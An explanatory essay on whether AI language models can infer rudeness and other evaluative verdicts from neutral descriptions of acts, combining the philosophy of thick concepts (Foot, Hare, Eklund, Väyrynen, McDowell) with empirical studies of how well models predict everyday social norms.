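# Can AI systems infer that something is rude, or otherwise good or bad, from a description of what happened?

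## What does it mean to infer that something was rude?

People often conclude from a short account of what someone did that the act was rude, kind or cruel. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. They make similar judgments when a user asks whether an email sounds curt or whether a friend behaved badly. How much trust those judgments deserve depends partly on a philosophical question, whether facts can ever settle that a word like "rude" applies. Researchers study the rest by experiment, giving models descriptions of everyday acts and comparing the answers with what people say.

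Suppose a guest at a dinner for eight gets up after the main course, takes her coat and goes home without saying goodbye to anyone, including the host. Most people who heard only this would probably call it rude. The etiquette experts in RNZ's *Is it ever okay to leave a party or social event without saying goodbye?* recommend thanking the host and saying goodbye whenever possible, because leaving silently can seem rude whatever the guest intended.

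If a hospital had just phoned her about her father, we would no longer call her rude, though we might mildly wish she had sent a message the next day. If the caller was really a friend on the night shift with some gossip, she was rude after all. If instead the host had asked everyone to slip out quietly because a baby was asleep upstairs, leaving silently would have been considerate, and going round the table shaking hands would have been rude.

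At a dinner in an Akan household in Ghana, a quick "thanks, goodbye" at the door might well not be enough, though it would satisfy the etiquette experts above. According to Harvard University's *Akwansrε ne Akwangya (Asking Permission to Leave and Saying Goodbye)*, a lesson for language learners, an Akan guest asks the host's permission to leave and needs a good reason, or she risks looking arrogant or disrespectful. The host customarily turns down the first request with "twεn kakra" ("wait a little") and later sees the guest out, sometimes as far as the bus stop.

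The verdict on the original story is defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable given the facts so far but a further fact can overturn it. In Fox News' *Is the 'Irish goodbye' rude?*, etiquette coach Alison Cheperdak says of such exits that it "depends on the scenario". A model has only the user's account, so a defeasible verdict is the best it can offer. We can fairly expect it to reach the verdict that the facts so far support, and to drop that verdict when a new fact calls for it.

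### Where description stops and the verdict starts

Inferring that something was rude means drawing an evaluative verdict from descriptive premises. A descriptive premise, such as "She left after the main course and spoke to no one", states what happened without expressing approval or disapproval. An evaluative verdict, such as "That was rude", is a conclusion that expresses one or the other.

Calling an act rude evaluates it, but also gives some information about what happened. Philosophers call concepts that both evaluate and describe thick. Other examples are cruel, generous and tactful. Thin concepts, such as good, bad and wrong, evaluate with little description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* notes that acts of any kind can be bad, but a selfish act has to involve putting oneself ahead of others to some degree. Similarly, embezzling from a pension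 fund is bad but not rude. Bernard Williams, the British philosopher who introduced the label in 1985, described thick concepts as both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". Whether they apply depends on the state of the world, and when they do apply, they often give someone a reason to act.

A model has a chance of inferring rudeness because "rude" is partly descriptive. "Bad" doesn't indicate which details of a dinner matter, whereas "rude" points towards offence, respect and what the people present could expect of one another. Philosophers disagree about how much this helps. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that any act fitting one particular description is rude, while defenders of shapelessness hold that the things an evaluative word applies to share no pattern that can be stated in non-evaluative terms.

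In *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy*, the philosopher Pascale Willemsen also describes experiments she ran with Kevin Reuter on whether speakers can take back the disapproval in a word like "rude". Participants rated how contradictory it sounded to, for instance, call Tom's act rude and add that one means nothing negative about Tom. They found this more contradictory than taking back a hint (such as saying "there is the door" and adding that nobody has to leave), but less contradictory than denying something that is strictly part of a word's meaning. The evaluation was harder to take back with negative words such as "rude" than with positive ones. Bianca Cepollaro, who comments on the work alongside Willemsen, notes that theorists on either side can explain away the part of the result that doesn't fit their view. Still, the finding supports treating "that was rude" as a verdict rather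 than as further description.

Many accounts of an event already contain a verdict on it. The same exit could be described as "she snubbed the host" or "she stormed out". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of calling an act murder rather than killing, which already evaluates it negatively. A model that reads "snubbed" and answers "rude" has shown that it knows some vocabulary, but it has inferred very little. A serious test therefore needs neutral wording. This is hard to write because "snubbed" also conveys the fact that she ignored the host on purpose, and a neutral version has to put that fact back in ("she looked at him, did not answer, and left"). The line between neutral and evaluative words is also not sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions "honest" as a word that may be purely descriptive or partly evaluative, with perhaps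 no fact about which.

### Predicting, judging and acting

A host who types the dinner story into a chatbot may want to know what people would say about the guest, or she may want the model's own judgement. She may instead give the model a task that depends on a judgement about manners, such as writing to the guest for her, without asking it to state that judgement. A model could do well at one of these tasks and badly at the others, but writers on the subject often treat a result about one as a result about all three.

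Some of the most detailed evidence concerns prediction. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) studied the unwritten rules about how appropriate a behaviour is in a situation. They used 555 scenes, each an act in a place, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. American participants rated the scenes from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The models' task was to estimate the average rating such participants would give.

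The researchers concede the difference but argue that the comparison is still fair. They think a person rating an act's appropriateness is mostly reporting a norm she believes others share, and only slightly her own taste. This seems largely right for manners. It would be odd to say that the silent exit was rude but that nobody at the table or anywhere in the country would mind it. It would not be odd to say the same of a cruel act, since whole societies have accepted cruel practices. So good prediction is probably closer to good judgement for rudeness than for cruelty or wrongness.

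The wording of the question may matter less than one would expect. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used ratings from 90 societies and normally asked models to predict the average survey answer. For 30 scenes, they also asked models directly how appropriate the act was in the named society. The two main patterns they were checking held under both wordings.

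Appropriateness is broader than rudeness. The survey Eriksson and colleagues used asked respondents what the main problem with each act was, if any, and the possible answers included vulgarity, inconsiderateness and a lack of sense. Rudeness overlaps with the first two, but an act can lack sense without being rude, such as doing a jigsaw puzzle on a bus. A model's success with appropriateness ratings is therefore indirect evidence about whether it can infer rudeness, though it is good evidence for acts whose only fault is a lack of consideration.

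A single model can give different answers about what is right and what people do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on 1,296 short prompts. In each prompt, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The prompt then asks whether it is right to report the act, whether people do report it, or whether "you" report it. When asked what is right, every model had a median share of answers in favour of reporting above 0.9. When the question was what people do, the share was much lower and varied considerably with the severity of the crime and the witness's closeness to the culprit. The models' answers about what they themselves would do were closer to their answers about what is right.

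The prediction in that result is about what people do, not what they would call right. Many people think one should report a brother who steals, but keep quiet when their own brother does it. Similarly, a model that answers "yes" to "do you report it?" has made a statement, and only a test of its conduct could show whether it acts that way.

The reasons behind a judgement also matter. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is the ability to give them for morally appropriate reasons. Given the plain dinner story, two models might both answer "rude", one because stories about early exits tend to use the word and the other because this host had reason to feel slighted.

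### How a model learns the word

A language model starts as a large network of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, developers feed it enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet, and the network predicts how each passage continues. After a poor prediction, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more likely. The text includes novels, advice columns, complaints and family quarrels, in which "rude" appears close to the acts that provoked it, so a network that gets good at prediction learns which circumstances tend to prompt people to use the word. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and collect human feedback on its replies, then adjust the numbers again to favour the replies that people prefer. Developers don't have to define "rude" at any stage, and few children are ever given a definition either. In mathematics,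 developers can automatically reward a model for a correct result, but manners have no answer key, so developers depend on what people wrote and on what the people giving feedback liked. The model therefore learns the habits of both groups.

At least one developer, Anthropic, defends its policy of leaving ethical terms undefined. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, Askell and Carlsmith write that when they use an ethical term without further explanation, they mean whatever it normally means in that context, and that neither people nor AI systems need to settle definitions before they can be reasonable about ethics. Their examples are goodness, virtue and wisdom, but the same reasoning applies to "rude". The practical drawback is that people can't look up what a given model counts as rude and have to test it to find out.

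### Measuring agreement with people

These tests use people's verdicts as the answer key, so a high score means that the model agrees with those particular people, who may have been wrong. The test examples should also be held out, meaning that the model did not see them in training, because otherwise it may score well only by remembering the answers. If a model was trained on a large part of the public internet, outsiders often cannot be sure that a published test meets this condition.

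Suppose people rate four acts at a dinner on the scale from 0 to 9, and two models estimate the average rating for each act. All the numbers are invented.

| Act | People's average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belching loudly at the table | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Leaving early without a goodbye | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Checking a phone during the meal | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Thanking the host | 8 | 9 | 8 |

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model classifies correctly. If everything below the midpoint of 4.5 counts as inappropriate, Model A misclassifies the phone case and scores 75%, while Model B scores 100%.

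Mean absolute error is the average distance between the estimates and the true values, ignoring direction. Model A is off by 1 every time, so its error is 1. Model B is off by 0, 1, 1 and 0, which averages 0.5.

Correlation, written r, measures how closely the estimates rise and fall with people's ratings. It runs from −1 to 1, and adding the same amount to every estimate does not change it, so Model A gets a perfect 1. For Model B, both columns average 4. People's ratings differ from that average by −3, −1, 0 and 4, and the model's estimates differ from it by −3, 0, −1 and 4. The products of these pairs add up to 25, and the squared differences add up to 26 in each column, so r is 25 divided by the square root of 26 × 26, or about 0.96. Squaring r gives the variance explained, R², which is about 0.92 here, meaning that the model's estimates account for about 92% of the variation in people's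 ratings.

Model A does better on correlation but worse on the other two measures. Its numbers are all too high but in the right order, whereas Model B's are closer overall but rank the silent exit and the phone the wrong way round. Strimling and colleagues found the same pattern in real data with two OpenAI models. GPT-5 explained 91% of the variance in Americans' average ratings, against 89% for the older GPT-4.5, but its mean absolute error was larger, at 0.81 points against 0.68. Some of that error comes from the survey, because each scene had only about 40 ratings, with a typical standard error of 0.32. Even a perfect estimate of what Americans think would have missed the measured averages by a fraction of a point.

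It also matters whether a correlation is computed across scenes or across societies. Scenes within one country range from belching in church to drinking water in the park, and a model can get a high correlation largely by telling such easy cases apart. Eriksson and colleagues instead take one scene at a time and correlate the model's estimates with people's ratings across societies. A model does well on that measure only if it can identify the societies where people mind the act more.

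## Do the facts settle whether an act was rude?

The people whose verdicts are used as the correct answers may be wrong, but some philosophers have doubted that facts alone could show this. On their view, two people could agree about everything that happened at a dinner and still disagree about whether the guest behaved badly, without either being mistaken. The British philosopher Philippa Foot rejected this view, and her main counterexample was the word "rude".

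### Why moral arguments might always break down

Foot (1958) wrote *Moral Arguments* in reply to the philosophers Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare. Both denied that statements of fact have any logical connection to statements of value, though they disagreed about what people do when they argue about right and wrong.

Stevenson thought that giving reasons for a moral verdict means trying to change someone's attitude by changing her beliefs. On his view, telling you that the guest ignored her host works as a reason if it leads you to disapprove. If you don't care, the reason has failed, but you haven't made an error, because there is no rule about which beliefs support which attitudes.

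Hare thought that moral arguments have an ordinary logical form: stealing is wrong, this is stealing, so this is wrong. The conclusion follows only given the principle that stealing is wrong. If someone questions that principle, defending it takes another argument of the same form, which relies on another principle. Eventually one person asserts a principle without arguing for it, and the other is free to deny it.

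Foot objected that both accounts let each person decide which facts are relevant, which we don't allow elsewhere. We would think poorly of a man who listened to all the evidence that the earth is round and then asked why he should believe it. In her view, people can't choose what counts as evidence of wrongdoing, just as they can't choose what counts as evidence of inflation or of a brain tumour.

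Facts could support a verdict by being evidence for it or, more strongly, by entailing it. One statement entails another if it cannot be true while the other is false, as "Ann is a widow" entails "Ann was married". Foot cared more about evidence, but she also argued that nobody had ruled out entailment. Her opponents reasoned that descriptive premises can't entail an evaluative conclusion because they lack some special feature of evaluative statements, such as expressing an attitude. Foot answered that they had not proved this. If they meant that a person can always accept the description and deny the verdict without contradiction, a single counterexample would refute them.

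### From offence to rudeness

The counterexample links two statements, which Foot labels O and R:

- O: behaviour of this kind causes offence by indicating a lack of respect.
- R: the behaviour is rude.

R, the claim that an act is rude, is evaluative by her opponents' own tests, because calling an act rude expresses mild disapproval and discourages people from doing it. "Rude" is still a term of condemnation even though a little rudeness is sometimes in order.

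Speakers can't apply "rude" to just anything, though. Foot thinks they apply it correctly to behaviour that fits O. Behaviour can show disrespect only because of a convention, as when a man keeps his hat on in someone else's house, or by its nature, as when one man pushes another out of the way. Some breaches of etiquette are not rude. By Foot's account, wearing flannels (casual trousers) to a formal dinner is rude, but wearing a dinner jacket for tennis is merely "not done".

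Suppose someone accepts O and denies R. If we asked what behaviour he does consider rude, he might say that a man is rude when he walks slowly up to a front door, and add that he doesn't think this offends anyone. Foot says the speaker is no longer talking about rudeness, so he doesn't have an unusual opinion about it. She compares him with someone who says "I am sitting on a pile of hay" and offers as evidence that the object has four wooden legs and a hard wooden back. That person is only using the words and doesn't mistakenly believe he is sitting on hay.

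Foot argues that the man couldn't have quite the attitude towards slow walkers that goes with "rude", because having that attitude involves believing that something like O is true. He could scold children for walking slowly, but he couldn't apologise for doing it himself, since he would have to admit that it had offended nobody. This is her reply to the objection that the comparison is unfair because "pile of hay" gets its meaning from the features of hay, whereas "rude" may get its meaning from the attitude it expresses, which the man may really have.

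She concludes that nobody can assert O and deny R. If that is enough for entailment, a descriptive premise entails an evaluative verdict.

Foot allows that a man might reject the whole practice of praising and blaming people with words such as "polite" and "rude". He would refuse to discuss etiquette, and arguments with him "would not so much break down as never begin". But once he accepts the question of whether an act was rude, he has to follow the rules for answering it. He can't accept O and then refuse to call the act rude because he happens to feel no disapproval, since evidence, Foot says, is not a medicine that one takes in the hope that it will work. If she is right, a judge who feels nothing about a snub can still correctly call it rude, and a language model's possible lack of feelings would not by itself stop it from doing the same.

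### Whose offence counts?

The argument works only if O is descriptive. In *What are Thick Concepts?*, Eklund (2011) asks whether O concerns behaviour that actually causes offence or behaviour that would justifiably cause it. He thinks that the actual-offence reading probably picks out the wrong acts and that the justified-offence reading isn't descriptive.

Cases that support him are easy to find. Suppose a guest refuses to drink a toast because he is a recovering alcoholic, and the host is offended by what he sees as a lack of respect. Few people would call the guest rude. A man who mimics a colleague's stammer is rude even if the colleague doesn't notice. Requiring justified offence gives the right answer in both cases, but deciding what the host and the colleague are entitled to mind is an evaluative judgement.

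Foot has a partial defence, because O is about a kind of behaviour. Mimicking a stammer is the kind of thing that offends people, whether or not it did on this occasion, and turning down a drink for medical reasons generally isn't. The defence is weaker when a whole group takes offence at something an outsider thinks it shouldn't mind. In some families, a woman who contradicts her father-in-law at the table offends everyone present. Foot's formula doesn't settle whether we should say that she was rude by that family's standards, or that she wasn't rude and the family is wrong to be offended.

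"Respect" raises the same difficulty. Lacking respect could mean showing less respect than one owes, which is evaluative. It could also mean doing something that the people present take as a sign of a low opinion of them. The second meaning is a descriptive claim about what people believe, even though those beliefs are evaluative. But it weakens the argument, since it seems consistent to say "they all took it as a slight, but it wasn't rude".

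The word "descriptive" is part of the difficulty. *On Eklund on Foot* (2024) argues that Foot could have meant either simply "non-evaluative" or something more complicated, and that Eklund has her view right only if she meant "non-evaluative". Foot complained that philosophers had explained their special sense of "descriptive" only by contrasting it with "evaluative".

Even if O fails as a general formula, facts may still settle particular cases. Eklund suggests taking a description of a paradigm of rude behaviour. The step from that description to "rude" may seem to hold by the meaning of the word, although nobody can say in general what rude acts have in common. This matters for language models, which have to judge cases but don't have to produce a formula. Whether the cases share any pattern at all is a separate dispute, and John McDowell and other defenders of shapelessness doubt that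 they do.

### Refusing the word

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare answered Foot in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) with a parallel argument about an ethnic slur. If "he causes offence by indicating a lack of respect" entails "he is rude", then "he is a native of Germany" should entail a sentence that calls him by a slur for Germans. The slur expresses contempt, so anyone who accepts that a man is German would be logically committed to despising him. This is absurd, and Hare thought the two arguments had the same form, so he concluded that both must be faulty.

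Hare argued that people who don't share the contempt use a neutral word, "German", without losing anything. He conceded that English rarely has a neutral equivalent for words such as "rude", but a speaker can make one by using a certain tone of voice or putting the word in inverted commas. She can call the guest "rude" and mean only that the guest did the sort of thing people call rude, without expressing disapproval herself.

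Slurs may differ importantly from thick terms, so later philosophers have rebuilt the argument with words such as "lewd". To oversimplify, suppose that "lewd" applies to overt displays of sexuality. By Foot's reasoning, "this is an overt display of sexuality" entails "this is lewd". If "lewd" in turn entails "bad in some way", then anyone who notices such a display must think it bad in some way. Eklund thinks Foot's argument fails because someone who rejects the prudish morality behind the word plainly can't accept this conclusion.

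Both encyclopedias that discuss the exchange express doubt that the reply goes far enough. A person's reluctance to say "lewd" doesn't make it false that the act was lewd. Likewise, if you hate the word "prune" and insist on "dried plum", the thing in your hand is still a prune. Foot introduced this comparison in order to reject it. She thought refusing to say "rude" was different, because the person who refuses is opting out of a whole practice of praise and blame. Eklund finds this concession damaging, because if the facts entail that an act was rude and therefore bad in some way, someone who stops using the word is only declining to state a truth.

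Foot took up the inverted-commas use in a second article, "Moral Beliefs" (1959). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she considered someone who admits that a man defended his family against a fearsome attacker, calls him "courageous" in inverted commas, and refuses to praise him for it. She answered that courage and the other main virtues benefit the people who have them. She thought everyone has reason to want the virtues, just as everyone has reason to want working limbs, because people need them for whatever they want to do. So in her view, a person who accepts the facts but sees nothing to value in courage is mistaken about his own interests.

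That answer is hard to extend to manners, and Foot later stopped defending it even for morality. In a 1972 article, she used etiquette as her clearest example of rules that give a person reasons only if he cares about being well-mannered. Someone who doesn't care is still ill-mannered when he breaks them. On this later view, the facts can settle that an act was rude without settling whether the person had any reason to avoid it. This seems about right for rudeness, and it concedes less than it appears to. A teenager who says "I know it was rude, and I don't care" is right that it was rude, and he hasn't contradicted himself.

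The inverted-commas use of "rude" also matters for interpreting a language model's answers. A model that replies "yes, that was rude" may only be reporting what people would call the act, and the reply would read the same if the model were making the judgement itself.

### Is the disapproval part of the meaning?

If calling an act rude only reports that it fits a description, Foot hasn't derived a value from a fact. So her argument depends on how closely the word "rude" is connected to disapproval. Bernard Williams describes thick concepts as both guided by the world and guiding action, which makes description and evaluation both part of the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many philosophers think "good" is guided by the world too, so as a definition this doesn't separate thick concepts from thin ones like "good".

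Willemsen and Judith Martens tested how thick terms are connected with action. In one study, participants read about Sally, who lists points for and against her options and writes that one of them would be, for example, rude or kind. Participants thought that thick terms counted strongly for or against an option, but that descriptive terms did not. In another study, Sally says that what Jim did was, for example, cruel, but that she isn't saying he should have acted differently. Participants found little contradiction in this, and their average rating was below the midpoint of the scale for every thick term. People evidently treat cruelty as a reason against an act, but they don't take "he should have acted differently" to be part of what "cruel" means.

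In *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty*, Väyrynen (2013) denies that thick concepts have any evaluative content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a person who calls a show lewd mainly asserts that it fits a description, with the disapproval in the background. Listeners pick up the disapproval because they know that people who use the word nearly always disapprove of what it describes.

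The main evidence that the evaluation is not part of a word's meaning comes from people who object to the word. Someone who sees nothing good about sexual restraint won't want to say "Isolde is chaste". She also won't want to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or ask "Is Isolde chaste?", although neither sentence says that Isolde is chaste. If the word asserted approval, she should have no objection to the denial. Speakers can apparently also set the usual evaluation aside, as in "The carnival was fun, but it just wasn't lewd. I hope it'll be lewd next year." Defenders of the rival view explain these sentences in other ways, and people's intuitions about them differ.

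If Väyrynen is right, the step from O to R leads only from one description to another, not to a value, and speakers supply the disapproval. That would defeat Foot's purpose in making the argument. But it would matter little to someone asking whether a machine can apply the word correctly, because the facts would then settle even more plainly than Foot supposed whether "rude" applies.

Willemsen and Reuter's experiments on taking back the disapproval in "rude" bear on the same question. Their first study, *Separability and the Effect of Valence* (2020), had 205 participants and covered eight thick terms. They expanded the design in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive* (2021) and analysed answers from 779 native English speakers. Each participant read sentences of only one type and rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). The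 table gives the 2021 averages for thick terms applied to behaviour.

| What the speaker takes back | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| A hint that depends on the situation | "There is the door", without meaning that you should leave | 2.70 |
| A hint that the words usually carry | "Zoe ate some of the cookies", without meaning that she left any | 3.04 |
| The praise in a positive thick term | "friendly", without meaning anything positive | 5.98 |
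| The criticism in a negative thick term | "rude", without meaning anything negative | 7.29 |
| Something the words strictly entail | "This is a couch", without meaning that it is furniture | 7.33 |

Participants found taking back the criticism in "rude" about as contradictory as denying that a couch is furniture. "Rude" on its own scored 7.65 for behaviour and 7.59 for character, slightly above the average for strict entailments. One of those entailments, from "this is a lake" to "it consists of water", scored only 6.10.

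It is less clear why negative words resist more than positive ones. In follow-up experiments from 2020, Willemsen and Reuter first checked whether their negative words were simply stronger. They were in fact weaker, as participants rated the badness of the negative behaviours at 7.1 and the goodness of the positive ones at 8.1. Another possibility was that people can easily imagine someone being too honest but not too cruel. A test reworded to stop people looking for such exceptions still found a gap between positive and negative words. A social explanation did best. Participants were asked whether a speaker who meant nothing negative should have avoided the negative word, and they agreed more strongly (6.9) than they did in the matching question about positive words (5.8).

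So the high score for "rude" may partly reflect disapproval of people who use harsh words carelessly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the experiments test only one blunt way of taking an evaluation back, which Väyrynen's view also predicts will fail. The examples that favour his view, such as Eklund's carnival example, take the evaluation back less directly. The experiments therefore count against the idea that the criticism in "rude" is an ordinary hint, but they don't show that it is part of the word's meaning. They also don't test Foot's own inference, because no participant was told that an act had caused offence by indicating a lack of respect and then asked whether one could deny that it was rude.

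Whatever links these words to their evaluations leaves traces in ordinary text. *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* found that patterns of word co-occurrence in large collections of text reliably predict how easily speakers can take back a thick term's evaluation. How pleasant or unpleasant the word feels also predicts this. Language models learn from co-occurrence patterns.

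### Two steps from the circumstances to the verdict

Foot starts from O, but people who ask whether an act was rude supply only the circumstances. Any judge, human or machine, must first infer O from those circumstances, which takes knowledge of people and customs, and then infer R from O, which takes a grasp of the concept of rudeness.

Foot's example of the man with the hat can be filled in without mentioning offence or respect. In an English village in 1958, a man calls on his neighbour. She shows him into the sitting room and gives him tea. He keeps his hat on for the whole visit.

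To reach O, the judge has to know that men in that place took their hats off indoors, and that keeping one on suggested that the visitor didn't think his hostess worth the trouble. The judge also has to assume that both of them knew this and that she noticed. Further facts can undermine the conclusion. The man may cover his head for religious reasons, or he may have explained at the door that he had a bandage under the hat. If the story were set today and the hat were a baseball cap, many hosts wouldn't mind.

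The judge needs no further information about the village to get from O to R. Someone who agrees that the hat slighted the hostess, but says it wasn't rude because the man broke no law, doesn't know what "rude" means, even if he knows everything about English manners in 1958. Another judge might call the man rude only because hats are unusual at tea, and say the same of a man who plays tennis in a dinner jacket. He is right about the hat, but he has confused being rude with doing what is "not done". The concept also includes some sense of how much offence is enough, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may vary with the context. For example, a remark that is acceptable between old friends might be rude at a funeral.

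Separating the steps explains how a verdict of rudeness can be defeasible even if O entails R. New facts can undermine the inference to O without affecting the entailment. The bandage takes away the reason for thinking that the act was disrespectful, so the judge doesn't conclude O.

A follow-up question can help locate a model's mistake. If a model answers that the man wasn't rude, a tester can ask it whether the neighbour would have felt slighted. If it answers no, it has probably misjudged the people or the custom. If it answers yes, it has more likely misapplied the word "rude", unless it treats the neighbour as having no right to feel slighted.

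That exception makes the separation less clean than it looks. If only justified offence counts, the judge has to make some evaluation before reaching O. Suppose the hostess takes offence because a workman sits down in her best armchair. A judge who knows the village can predict that she will mind, and perhaps that all her friends would too, but can't tell from that knowledge whether they are right to. In most everyday cases nobody would ask whether the offence is justified, and the hard part is knowing the people and the customs. But cases like the armchair raise the old dispute about facts and values again.

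### Words without a formula

Foot meant her argument about rudeness to lead to one about morality. She thought that "wrong" and "duty" also have rules of evidence, which involve harm, benefit and importance. If people insisted that no one should look at hedgehogs by moonlight but couldn't say why it mattered, she would not count this as a moral rule. A man who says that torture is permissible has to answer the objection that it does harm, and he can't decide for himself what counts as harm.

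This gives a judge much less to go on than O does. Foot offers no sentence about harm that entails "wrong", and says that the exact relation between the two needs "the most patient investigation". Even thick terms differ in how easily they can be inferred from neutral facts. Eklund observes that arguing from such facts to "murder" seems no easier than arguing to "a killing that was wrong", so "murder" doesn't provide the shortcut that "rude" seems to.

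Foot also accepted that moral arguments often break down. She thought that one person may fail to understand the other because moral points can be subtle and take experience and imagination to follow. But she denied that each side is free to choose its own evidence. She also thought that etiquette is conventional in a way that morality is not. A judge who knows a society's conventions well knows most of what is needed to tell what is rude there, but could know all of them and still be wrong about what is cruel or unjust.

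## Is there a pattern in rude acts that a machine could learn?

A language model has to learn the word "rude" from cases, without being given Foot's formula or any other, so it matters what the cases have in common. Keeping a hat on in a neighbour's sitting room, pushing past someone in a doorway and leaving a dinner without a word look nothing alike, and in the right circumstances any of them could be inoffensive. If defenders of shapelessness are right, rude acts share no hidden resemblance that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms, and it is puzzling what a machine could learn from examples.

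### McDowell's outsider

The philosopher John McDowell raised the problem in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). Non-cognitivists hold that evaluative statements express attitudes and don't describe the world. They have to explain why people apply words like "cruel" and "rude" to some acts and not others. According to Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, they answer that a thick concept such as rudeness can be separated into a descriptive component and an evaluative one, and that a person could master the descriptive component without evaluating anything. "Rude" would then describe a certain kind of behaviour, and speakers would add their disapproval.

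If that were right, an outsider could learn which acts people call rude without taking any interest in why they mind. He would study some examples, find the descriptive feature and use it to predict new cases. McDowell doubts that this is always possible. He accepts that someone can predict how a word will be used without sharing the attitude behind it, as an atheist may know well what believers would call blasphemous. But the outsider in his argument hasn't even tried to understand the attitude.

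Suppose the outsider hears people's verdicts on the silent exits from the dinner for eight and concludes that silent exits are rude unless there is an emergency or an instruction from the host. Then he hears of a guest who said a warm goodbye to everyone at the table except the host. His rule doesn't cover her because she didn't leave silently, but anyone who understands what hosts care about can see that she was rude. He can add a clause about hosts, but he may need another clause for the next case.

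In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes similar examples from McDowell's sympathisers. Margaret Little suggests that it might be cruel to kick a dog, make fun of someone who is easily hurt or forget to put someone on a party's guest list. She thinks nobody can say what these acts have in common, or why the pain of a spinal tap is different, without using the concept of cruelty. In Simon Kirchin's example, refusing to share chocolate with a child who badly wants it might be cruel. Refusing can be kind if it protects her teeth, but sharing may be kinder after all if someone has just hurt her feelings. Kirchin thinks one could keep adding details like these indefinitely.

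McDowell accepts that two acts can't differ in value unless they also differ in some other way (supervenience), but he argues that this doesn't guarantee a pattern. However many rude acts we list, there may be no way to group all and only the rude ones in non-evaluative terms, and seeing why they belong together may require understanding "rude" itself. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, he argues that even a pupil who learns to continue a series of numbers can't grasp the rule independently of the inclinations she acquired while learning it.

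On this account, people agree about new cases because they share interests, feelings and a sense of what resembles what. Wittgenstein called this shared background a form of life. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2012) describes an elderly man who dances in colourful costumes for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognise this as filial piety, the respect children owe their parents. A foreigner could watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common and still not know why they are called filial piety.

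McDowell claims only that there may be no non-evaluative pattern, and Väyrynen reads him as removing a prejudice rather than offering a positive argument for shapelessness. This is a problem for a non-cognitivist who takes the pattern for granted, but it doesn't show that a machine must fail to recognize rudeness.

### The argument from learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, think there has to be a pattern. They begin with the way descriptions drive our verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. We change our minds on learning that she did it to save a life, and change them back on learning that many more people died as a result. Put together from Tsu's account, their argument about learning runs as follows:

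1. People learn an evaluative word from a limited number of examples, because they can't meet every case to which it applies.
2. They can then apply the word to new cases, and they do so fairly consistently.
3. The best explanation is that the old and new cases have something in common, which people have picked up.
4. An evaluative word applies to an act because of what the act is like in non-evaluative respects.
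5. So the acts share a descriptive pattern, even if it is enormously complex and nobody can state it.

The fourth step is meant to rule out the reply that the acts have only their rudeness in common. If a host minds Anna using her phone at the table but doesn't mind Ben using his, we expect him to mention some difference, such as that Ben's wife is about to give birth. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that if right acts were "a mess" at the descriptive level, it would be incredible that people picked them out so consistently.

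Jackson, Pettit and Smith use the word "pattern" broadly. Wittgenstein argued that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping resemblances. Some might share one feature, others a second, and others a third. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all games would still share the property of having at least one of the three. Similarly, if every rude act involved ignoring, mocking or interrupting someone, rude acts would have a pattern even though no single kind of behaviour was common to them all. Tsu points out that a bare list of every instance would be too trivial to count, so the pattern has to consist of features that different cases can share.

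### Learning without a common feature

Tsu rejects the third step and collects several other explanations of how people manage. One objection, from the philosopher Jay Garfield, is that a pattern people could grasp would have to be short and clear. Someone should then have been able to state it, yet hardly anyone has tried to do so for "game". Tsu says that if Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that people pick up a pattern they can't put into words, they need to explain how people do this.

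This objection is less convincing than it used to be. Face-recognition software relies on millions of adjusted numbers, and nobody can restate what it has learned as instructions a person could follow. People may learn differently, but learning a pattern that nobody can put into words is no longer mysterious.

Tsu's other explanations are more plausible accounts of what people do. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify robins as birds faster than penguins, which suggests that they have learned what typical birds are like rather than what all birds share. John Horty explains competence with a concept as a grasp of defaults, which are generalisations that hold unless something defeats them. If we are told that Tweety is a bird, we infer that Tweety flies, but we withdraw the inference when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Horty's account fits manners very well, because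 verdicts about manners can also be defeated. Leaving a dinner silently is rude by default, but not if the guest has just had a call from the hospital.

But typical features and defaults are regularities too. Someone who has learned that birds usually have feathers and fly can describe birds without using the word "bird", and his description will fit most of the birds he meets. If rude acts have typical descriptive features, even McDowell's outsider could identify them much better than chance. These accounts show that learning "rude" doesn't require a feature that all rude acts share, but not that non-evaluative descriptions are useless to a learner.

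Tsu also mentions jade, a name people consistently use for both jadeite and nephrite, although the two differ in structure and chemical composition. He thinks "either jadeite or nephrite" is too trivial to count as the kind of pattern that would support moral principles. But a learner could easily memorise its two entries. Learning would become difficult only if the list were endless, as Kirchin thinks the variations on kindness are.

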